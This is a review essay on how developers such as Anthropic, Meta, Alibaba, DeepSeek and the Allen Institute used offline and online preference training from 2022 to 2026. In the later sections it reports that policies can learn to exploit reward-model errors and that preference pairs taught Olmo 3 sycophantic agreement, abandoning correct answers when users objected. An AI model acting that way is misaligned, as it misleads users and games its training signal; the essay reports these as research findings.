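Companies that train models for their own products rarely publish tightly controlled experiments. Their technical reports mostly describe what a team did, give a sentence or two of reasons, and leave out most of what failed, but they are still the best record of how these companies train models. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta trained on responses from their own models, and Anthropic and Meta regularly collected new human comparisons. Offline DPO on other models' responses then spread among smaller groups, and in 2024 several developers combined DPO with newly sampled responses.

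### Keeping the reward model up to date

OpenAI's labellers compared responses from the company's own models, mostly versions not yet trained with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues also took prompts from people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on a public test page, so the prompts resembled what users would ask the final model.

In April 2022, Anthropic described a more regular procedure, called iterated online RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare the policy's responses, and added these comparisons to the existing data. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the cycle.

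Developers collected new comparisons to fill a gap in the reward model's training data. The first data came from weaker models and contained few very good responses, so the reward model's scores were least reliable for the kind of response that a well-trained policy writes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, gives the same explanation and adds that repeated labelling is expensive and slow.

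A policy's responses also become less varied during reinforcement learning, which makes comparisons between them less informative. Anthropic partly avoided this by showing crowdworkers responses from several versions of the model, from different rounds and different points in training. Xiong and colleagues later suggested a similar method as a practical substitute for their exploring policy.

Crowdworkers preferred the model trained this way to an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset. The comparison was not quite fair, because the newer model also had about 20% more data, better settings, and a reward model that could process longer conversations. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two runs with equal amounts of data, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose data included the newer comparisons. This gave Anthropic controlled evidence for refreshing its data a year before DPO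 existed. Because the experiment changed both the responses and their labels, it supports collecting fresh comparisons but doesn't show that sampling fresh responses would help on its own.

### Llama 2 and its five versions

Meta published a fuller account in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The team began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 demonstrations. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as those the annotators had written, so they decided that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses than writing them.

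Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. New comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train successive versions of the chat model, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Like Anthropic, Meta wanted to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed, so it collected preferences on the latest versions before each new round of tuning.

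Until V4, these rounds used only rejection sampling. For each prompt, the model generated several responses, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on it as if it were a demonstration. After V4, the team also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. The two methods differ in how recent their samples are. Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one from the policy it has just updated. Touvron and colleagues noted that repeating the rounds makes this difference smaller, which anticipates Meta's 2025 finding that slightly old responses work about as well as new ones.

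Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses for rejection sampling. The smaller models learned from its best responses, so at this stage their training was off-policy.

Training on only the newest responses also caused a problem, as V3 was trained solely on samples from V2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds the team added the best samples from all earlier versions, which they said fixed the problem, though they gave no figures. They also kept old public comparisons in the reward model's training data. They saw no harm in this and thought the variety might make it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

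PPO was demanding at this scale. One iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and the team ran between 200 and 400 iterations, or 18 to 37 hours in total. Generating text was at first about 20 times slower than it should have been because of how the team had divided the model among processors, which they also had to work around.

### Offline DPO in open models

Few groups outside the large companies could pay for new human labels every week. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the Claude and Llama 2 projects had shown that online iterative RLHF can improve models considerably, but outsiders lacked full access to the data and training details. By May 2024, researchers had still hardly explored iterative DPO.

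Offline DPO needed neither a labelling operation nor a system for generating responses during training. *Zephyr* (2023), from Hugging Face, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four responses from a range of other models, rated by GPT-4. The team called the method "distilled" DPO because the preferences came from a stronger model instead of people. DPO changed the model's manner. When asked to roast the user, it wrote a list of insults before DPO and offered constructive criticism afterwards.

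The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used the same dataset for Tülu 2, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), and applied DPO to models with up to 70 billion parameters. To reduce the computing resources needed for supervised fine-tuning, the team also tried QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 56.1%, against 73.9% with full training.

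Neither Zephyr nor Tülu 2 generated new responses during training. The institute's next report, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), describes their methods as simpler and cheaper than those of the closed laboratories, and says that both models did well in chat but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions. The larger companies also had more and better data, so offline training may not be the cause.

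A fixed dataset becomes less useful as models improve. Lambert and colleagues found that their new preference data for Tülu 3 beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect the gap was wider for the larger model because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models. In another test, they kept the prompts from three public datasets but generated new responses and labels with more recent models, which again improved DPO's results. A developer can therefore improve offline training by replacing old responses with better ones, even if the new ones also come from other models. Tang and colleagues found that better responses barely helped, but theirs all came from a single strong policy with a narrow range, while the Tülu 3 data came from many models.

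### Llama 3 and DPO in rounds

With Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta kept the rounds of Llama 2 but replaced PPO with DPO. As the Llama team explained in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it ran six rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Collect new human comparisons and train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Sample between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
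3. Fine-tune the pretrained model on these responses and other examples.
4. Run DPO, mainly on the most recent batches of comparisons.

The team trained the reward model on all its comparisons, old and new, but used mostly new ones for DPO, because responses from recent models were closer to what the policy itself would write. For both, it left out pairs in which the annotator saw little difference between the responses.

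The responses in each pair came from two different models, which could differ in training data and methods. Some models specialized in code or in languages other than English. Annotators could also edit the better response, adding a third version that ranked above both. The policy being trained therefore often wrote neither response, and these pairs would not count as on-policy under Guo and colleagues' strict definition. However, the models that produced them were closely related to the policy, unlike those used for Zephyr.

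The Llama team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The team gave no figures for this comparison. It also wrote that it had wanted a simple procedure and that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

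This result is consistent with the experiments in which PPO beat offline DPO. Meta trained with DPO on recent human comparisons of responses from recent models, which removed most of the mismatch that weakens offline DPO. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings, and the Llama team did not say how much it had tuned PPO.

Meta added a term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss. The term directly raises the probability of the preferred response, which counteracts DPO's tendency to make both responses less likely. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the loss, such as the one that marks the end of a response. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at the same time. The team suspected that this made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

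Fine-tuning the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on programming examples it had generated itself did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. The team then ran the generated programs, tested them, and asked the model to correct the ones that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The final dataset contained about a million examples, all of which had passed every check. This was imitation rather than preference training, but it fits the argument that a model's own responses add little unless something outside the model judges them.

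### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used both offline and online DPO on the same model. The team first trained it on a fixed set of pairs. Some pairs came from annotators' rankings of responses from Qwen models of different sizes. Automatic methods produced many others, for example by pairing a maths solution that reached the right answer with one that did not, or by running programs against tests.

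The second stage was online DPO, in which a reward model selected the best and worst of several responses from the current policy. Yang and colleagues said little about why they added this stage, except that reward models give immediate feedback. They also stressed that they wanted to minimise human labelling, and a reward model makes it practical to label new responses continually. They published no results for the offline stage alone, so their report doesn't show how much the online stage contributed.

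The Qwen2.5 team kept offline DPO but replaced online DPO with GRPO. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the choice between offline and online training depended on the task. The team used offline DPO for maths, programming and similar problems, where a program can check the answers but a reward model often judges them poorly. It sampled responses to new questions from its own fine-tuned model, then used responses that passed the checks as the preferred ones and those that failed as the rejected ones. After further checks by people and programs, the team had about 150,000 pairs and trained on them once with DPO.

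These pairs were therefore on-policy at the start, and the policy had little time to move away from them in a single pass. The team correctly called this stage offline, but its training was much less off-policy than Zephyr's.

The team then used GRPO to train the model for qualities that a reward model can score, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The policy generated eight responses to each question. The team started with the questions whose responses differed most in score, because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. Each episode produced 2,048 responses, the size of one training batch, which suggests that the team used each response for a single update before sampling new ones.

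The reward model's training data also covered many stages of the policy's training. It included the DPO pairs and responses from Qwen models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. This addresses the problem that Anthropic and Meta had described.

### Tülu 3's comparisons

Lambert and colleagues published more of their experiments than the large companies did, including several that failed. They built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For most preference pairs, they sampled responses to a prompt from four models, had GPT-4o rate each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and paired the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one.

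To make some of the data on-policy, they also created pairs in which their own fine-tuned model wrote one response and another model wrote the other. They started with 19,444 of these and 96,911 off-policy pairs, then added data from other sources. The pairs labelled on-policy made up only about 7% of the final 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 6% of the 334,302 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model. In a test with the same prompts, including on-policy pairs gave a higher average score than using off-policy pairs alone. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better when at least one response in each pair comes from the starting model.

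The team also compared training methods on UltraFeedback, using an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The best method was length-normalized DPO. This divides each response's log probability ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so that long responses don't have a larger effect simply because they are long:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

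| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

These results are weak evidence that DPO is better than PPO. The team tried six settings for length-normalized DPO and only two for PPO. Reducing passes through the data from three to one, with nothing else changed, raised the score of length-normalized DPO from 53.4 to 57.3, a gain about twice its lead over PPO. The team tried ordinary DPO only with three passes, so its low score may also be due to training for too long on a fixed dataset.

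Later in the project, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO again, with the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same preference data. PPO scored slightly lower and used about 14 times as much machine time, taking about 28 hours on two machines while DPO took about four hours on one. They had not tuned the reward model and acknowledged that PPO might do better with more work. They chose DPO because it needed less compute and let them test more datasets.

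The Tülu 3 team had less success with other ways of using new responses. They tried the online DPO method of Guo and colleagues on maths problems, with a reward model as the judge, but scores barely changed on GSM8K, a test of school-level problems, and fell on the harder MATH test. In Meta's 2025 experiments, online DPO produced large gains on maths, but there a program checked the answers. The difference suggests that the Tülu 3 reward model judged maths poorly, although the Tülu 3 model had already gone through offline DPO, which could also explain the weaker results. Rejection sampling brought only small gains for the computation it required, and the team found that publicly available judges often failed to pick the best response.

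Online training did help when a program could check the result. After DPO, the team used PPO with verifiable rewards on about 30,000 maths problems and precise instructions. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one earned 0. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 405-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 59.9% to 67.3%. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning still came from DPO. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over all tests from 60.6 to 64.7, and PPO then raised it to 65.1. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 72.6 to 76.2 with DPO and did not change with PPO.

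### How the methods and reasons differed

The table lists who wrote the responses in each project, how often the developers replaced them, and why they chose the method.

| Model | Preference training | Who wrote the responses | How often they were new | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO | OpenAI's models | Some new comparisons; new PPO samples at every step | Make the model do what users intend |
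| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | Several recent versions of the model | New comparisons about weekly; new PPO samples at every step | The reward model was unreliable for very good responses |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Rejection sampling, later also PPO | Recent versions of the model | New comparisons weekly; new samples in each round | The reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes |
| Zephyr and Tülu 2 (2023) | DPO | Other models | Never | Simpler and cheaper, according to Lambert and colleagues |
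| Llama 3 (2024) | Rejection sampling and DPO | Recent Llama models | In each of six rounds | Recent data is closer to the policy; DPO was cheaper and better than PPO |
| Qwen2 (2024) | DPO in two stages | Qwen models, then the current policy | Fixed, then continually | Less human labelling and immediate feedback |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | DPO, then GRPO | The fine-tuned model, then the current policy | Fixed, then at every step | Reward models judge some tasks poorly |
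| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards | Mostly other models, then the current policy | Fixed, then at every step | DPO was simpler and cheaper than PPO for general preferences |

The reason for sampling new responses changed with the method. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and Meta sampled them mainly to keep a reward model accurate. Llama 3 was trained with DPO, in which the policy learns directly from the preference pairs, so the concern became whether those pairs resembled the policy's own responses. Sampling new responses addressed both concerns, which made it easy for Meta to keep its labelling process when it changed the algorithm.

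DPO also suited human labelling, because people can label a large batch between rounds but not at every training step. A developer that relies on fresh human judgements will therefore tend to train in rounds, whichever algorithm it uses. The developers in the table that sampled at every step scored the samples with a reward model or a program that checks answers.

By late 2024, developers still disagreed about which tasks needed online training. The Qwen2.5 team used offline DPO for tasks with checkable answers and online training for general preferences. Lambert and colleagues used online training for checkable tasks and offline DPO for general preferences. Both teams trained online where they trusted whatever scored the responses, so the quality of their reward models may explain the difference. The Qwen2.5 team trained its reward model on responses from models at many stages of training,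 while Lambert and colleagues trained theirs once and did not tune it.

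## Published training methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers used more online training in 2025 and 2026. Meta made online reinforcement learning central to Llama 4's training, and DeepSeek later published a method with no DPO stage. But the Allen Institute for AI still ran DPO on pairs of responses from other models before training Olmo 3 online, and it measured a benefit from the DPO stage. By then, sampling from the current policy was standard for tasks where a program or an AI judge can score the responses. Fixed preference data remained useful alongside online sampling, although researchers have since found that training on such data can have unwanted side effects.

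### Online training moves to the centre

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without preference pairs. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model and used simple rules to check each answer and its format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had found that a policy may learn to exploit their errors in large-scale training. It also gave up on scoring each step of the reasoning, partly because it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

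Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) describes training the models with light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. This was a change from Llama 3.1, released nine months earlier, which Meta trained with rounds of rejection sampling and DPO. Meta warned that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can "over-constrain" a model, so that it explores too little during online training and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, programming and maths.

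This warning makes sense because methods such as GRPO learn only from differences in score, and a policy can't learn to favour an approach it never tries. Meta therefore removed more than half of its fine-tuning data, choosing examples that Llama models had tagged as easy. For Behemoth, its largest model, it removed 95%. During online training, Meta also repeatedly used the current model to filter prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty.

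The final round of DPO dealt with "corner cases" in response quality and helped balance reasoning against conversation. Meta gave no measurements for the separate stages, so its post is good evidence of what the company did but not of how much each choice helped. Meta also did not say who wrote the responses in the DPO pairs.

For its next generation of models, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in areas such as maths and programming, and then combined them into one model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It used rules and test cases to score the tasks that were easy to check.

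For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative reward model, which reasons about a response before scoring it. DeepSeek trained the policy itself to do this judging as well as to write responses, and said that it needed only a small set of human annotations as a result. This arrangement may also help with the problem that led Anthropic and Meta to collect new comparisons regularly, since the judge changes along with the policy. But a policy that judges its own responses may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

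DeepSeek combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and training moves its probability for each possible next token towards the probability that the relevant specialist gives. With $\pi_{E_i}$ for the specialists and $w_i$ for their weights, the student minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Like the drift penalty in RLHF, this KL divergence is an average over the trained model's own responses, so DeepSeek had to keep sampling from the student during training. On-policy distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

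Sampling on this scale can distort training in ways that a fixed dataset can't. If a machine stops partway through a response and the system restarts the response, short responses are more likely to finish than long ones, and the policy gradually learns to write shorter responses. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as soon as the model generates it, so an interrupted response can resume where it stopped.

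### What developers leave out

DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of these models. Developers of closed models generally publish less. In the introduction to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe the training data and methods of several proprietary models as opaque. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Meta had explained its preference training for three generations of Llama.

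This is a general criticism from a team that favours open releases, not a check of each company's documents. But if it is right, outsiders can't tell whether these models went through an offline preference stage, and OpenAI and Anthropic's 2022 papers are a poor guide to their current methods.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how it was trained either. Liu and colleagues list Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and Gemma 4 from Google among recent open-weight models, and note that most such releases document their training recipes only partly or not at all. The methods that developers have chosen to publish may therefore not be typical.

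### Olmo 3 trains offline first

Olmo 3 is much better documented because the Allen Institute released its data, code and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two main versions are Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning.

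For the Think version, the team built 200,000 preference pairs without judging individual responses. Every preferred response came from Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one came from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about 50 times smaller. The institute's earlier method needed responses from many models, but few open models produced the long reasoning that the Think version required.

Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered an early 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning lowered the average because the preferred responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from.

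They also tested whether the offline stage was still worthwhile when online training followed it. The average score after supervised fine-tuning was 70.1. Adding 1,000 steps of online training raised it to 71.9, adding DPO alone raised it to 72.7, and adding DPO followed by online training raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

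Both teams used DPO sparingly, so this may not contradict Meta's warning about it. The Olmo team trained on each preference pair once and tuned the number of pairs, because too many made the model worse at some tasks. After DPO, the model's responses were less varied, consistent with Meta's account. But when the model had up to 32 attempts at a competition maths problem, it was more likely than before to solve it at least once. Online training therefore had more correct answers to reinforce.

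The two stages also improved different abilities. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Think model after each stage, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

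DPO provided most of the improvement in programming and chat, while online training provided all of the improvement in following precise instructions. The pattern was different for the Instruct version of the same size. Its AIME score rose from 7.2 to 20.4 with DPO, then to 32.5 with online training. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 with DPO, then fell to 40.9 with online training.

The online stage of Olmo 3's training used a modified version of GRPO. Programs checked responses to maths, coding and precise instruction-following tasks, and Qwen3-32B scored chat responses between 0 and 1. The team removed the KL penalty, as had become common, and saw no over-optimization of the reward or loss of stability. That penalty matters in Song and colleagues' theory, but it can't be the reason this stage worked, although the clipping rule still limited each update.

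The training was also not strictly on-policy. One set of machines generated responses while another updated the model. The generating machines could receive new weights in the middle of a response, so one response could contain text from several successive versions of the policy. This setup made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy, which agrees with Meta's finding that slightly old responses work well.

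Even so, sampling used most of the compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team used 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train on them. In one typical run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The Olmo team took its method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", even if neither is better than the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response would then be useless or harmful, but preference training on the pair could make the model better than that response.

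Geng and colleagues tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training, so all the responses in the experiments below had fewer than that.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
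| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

DPO trained the model to add more headings rather than to aim for three, and after training it turned nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can push a model's behavior far beyond the examples in its data, which would be harmful if the preference pairs rewarded the wrong quality.

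The effect was much smaller when the researchers paired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own responses with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's responses lowered the average to 63.2.

A more practical test used the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. DPO on the model's original preference data, which used responses from strong models and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000, raised the average to 63.0. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, even though the 3B Qwen model averaged only 57.5. Model size was also a reasonable substitute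 for a judge, because GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs.

The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A larger quality gap generally gave better results, but the benefit levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Two pairings made the model worse, both with preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The preferred and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Since both were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model wrote, it may have been learning to avoid good responses.

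### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that gives each input one of two labels. A student learns to prefer a stronger teacher's label over a weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the preferred and rejected labels are the same and cancel out. When they disagree, exactly one is right, more often the stronger one. The disagreements therefore contain useful information even if both teachers are worse than the student.

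In the proof, each model is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. $N$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors.

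For example, cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 60% and 53%, and give a useful signal of 0.128. If the errors point in unrelated directions and there are 10,000 dimensions, the second term is typically about 0.007, so the two weaker teachers can improve the student. Training must also stop at the right time, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

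Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, and their errors may be related, since they learn from similar text. If a student already has a fault, and the stronger teacher has more of it than the weaker one, $N$ is large and training can make the fault worse.

Tang and colleagues' experiments also suggest caution. They paired responses from early and late online policies, which increased the difference in quality but didn't help offline training. They used IPO, a much smaller policy and narrower tasks, any of which could explain the different result. Geng and colleagues compared their pairs with other offline data, not with online training, so their results don't contradict the evidence that fresh responses work better. Their results do show that offline data can be effective without strong models to write or judge it.

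### Combining and reusing the pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team combined the two kinds of preference data. It first updated its older method with newer models and a better GPT judge, but the average score was no higher than with the old data. This was probably because nearly all the models now wrote good responses, so the two responses in a pair differed little. The average rose from 55.4 to 57.4 when the team made sure to include weak models and chose the worst response as the rejected one. Pairs from the two Qwen models gave 57.6, and a mixture of both kinds gave 60.4.

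Larger models also tend to write longer answers, so the pairs taught the model to be wordy. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team limited the difference in length between the two answers in each pair to 100 tokens. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the model did better after online training, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of the limited space for each response.

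These pairs are public, and in September 2026 Liu and colleagues used 150,000 of the Think pairs to train Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. It sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, so it uses 2.8 billion parameters per token.

At first, DPO made the model less accurate, although the same recipe didn't harm an ordinary model in this way. The team traced the decline to mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts. With these mechanisms on, DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when they were off. After the team switched them off, DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning. A preference dataset that works well for one model may therefore need different training settings for another.

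Instella-MoE then went through two online stages. The team used GRPO to train a specialist in following instructions, then used on-policy distillation to combine it with the DPO model from the offline stage. The specialist was the teacher for instruction-following prompts, and the DPO model was the teacher for all others. The finished model averaged 73.2, slightly above the 72.0 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one stage.

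### What else a pair of models can teach

When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the label only records which model wrote each response. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response, the reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Training therefore rewards whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, including habits that nobody meant to teach.

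One such habit is sycophantic agreement, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured it in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the later online stage did not reverse the increase.

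The pairs from the two Qwen models caused most of the effect. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered the rate to 0.6%. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs had less than half the effect of training on the full dataset. In another test with 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

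No individual example seems to cause the problem. Only 4% of the dataset consisted of conversations with several turns. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Blank and colleagues found the same problem with six other preference losses, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses caused a much smaller increase. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the problem, so a developer would need to test the models that write the responses.

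Differences in style can also mislead training. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one feature, such as a bulleted list, predicts which response is preferred. If the feature appears in a fraction $q_C$ of the larger model's responses and $q_R$ of the smaller model's, the prediction is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|q_C - q_R|$$

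If the larger model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, you can pick the preferred response 75% of the time from lists alone. A policy can then lower its DPO loss by writing more lists instead of better answers. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style stays the same. With many models, a given style appears less consistently in the preferred response.

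Curci and colleagues compared the two approaches on a supervised 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, using the same prompts. Data from many models, with an AI judge, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with single-pair data. Data from more models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models tested.

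These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that single-pair data matched the original preference data on both Tülu 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The choice of Qwen models probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues also tried pairs from the Olmo and Gemma families. They trained mostly smaller or older models, which may matter, but neither study settles the question.

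The Olmo 3 Think pairs all came from the same two Qwen models. Instella-MoE was also trained on those pairs, so any bias in them could have spread to a second developer's model. Olmo 3 Instruct has some protection against such bias because about half of its pairs came from a wider range of models.

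## Dates, citations and design choices as evidence of influence

Published documents offer four kinds of clue about whether research led developers to rely more on fresh responses: the order papers and models appeared in, the papers developers cited, whether developers adopted ideas found only in the research, and what researchers wrote about their own motives. The clearest sign of influence is in 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), which names a theoretical paper as an inspiration.

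### Dates

A paper can't have influenced a model that came before it. The table gives the month each research paper first appeared and the month of each developer's main report.

| Date | Research | Developers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | – | Anthropic's assistant |
| July 2023 | – | Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | Xiong and colleagues | – |
| February 2024 | Guo and colleagues | – |
| April 2024 | Xu, Fu and colleagues; Tajwar and colleagues | – |
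| May 2024 | Tang and colleagues; *RLHF Workflow* | – |
| June 2024 | Song and colleagues | – |
| July 2024 | – | Qwen2; Llama 3 |
| November 2024 | – | Tülu 3 |
| December 2024 | – | Yi-Lightning; Qwen2.5 |
| March 2025 | Swamy and colleagues | – |
| April 2025 | – | Llama 4 |
| June 2025 | Lanchantin and colleagues | – |
| January 2026 | Kim and colleagues | – |

The earliest of these papers came five months after Llama 2 and 20 months after Anthropic's assistant, so none of the research in the table can explain why the two companies began collecting comparisons on their latest models every week.

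The Qwen2 and Llama 3 reports appeared within weeks of Song and colleagues' paper. By then the Llama team had finished six rounds of training, each with a new batch of human comparisons, so it must have settled on that plan much earlier. Meta had also released a first instruction-tuned Llama 3 model by May, when *RLHF Workflow* described a reward model built on it. The coverage proofs therefore came too late to have shaped most of the work on either model.

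The two earliest papers appeared early enough that they could have influenced Qwen2. Guo and colleagues posted their first version on 7 February 2024, about five months before the Qwen2 report, and Xiong and colleagues posted theirs two months before Guo's. A team that already had a reward model and a working version of DPO could have tried online DPO in that time.

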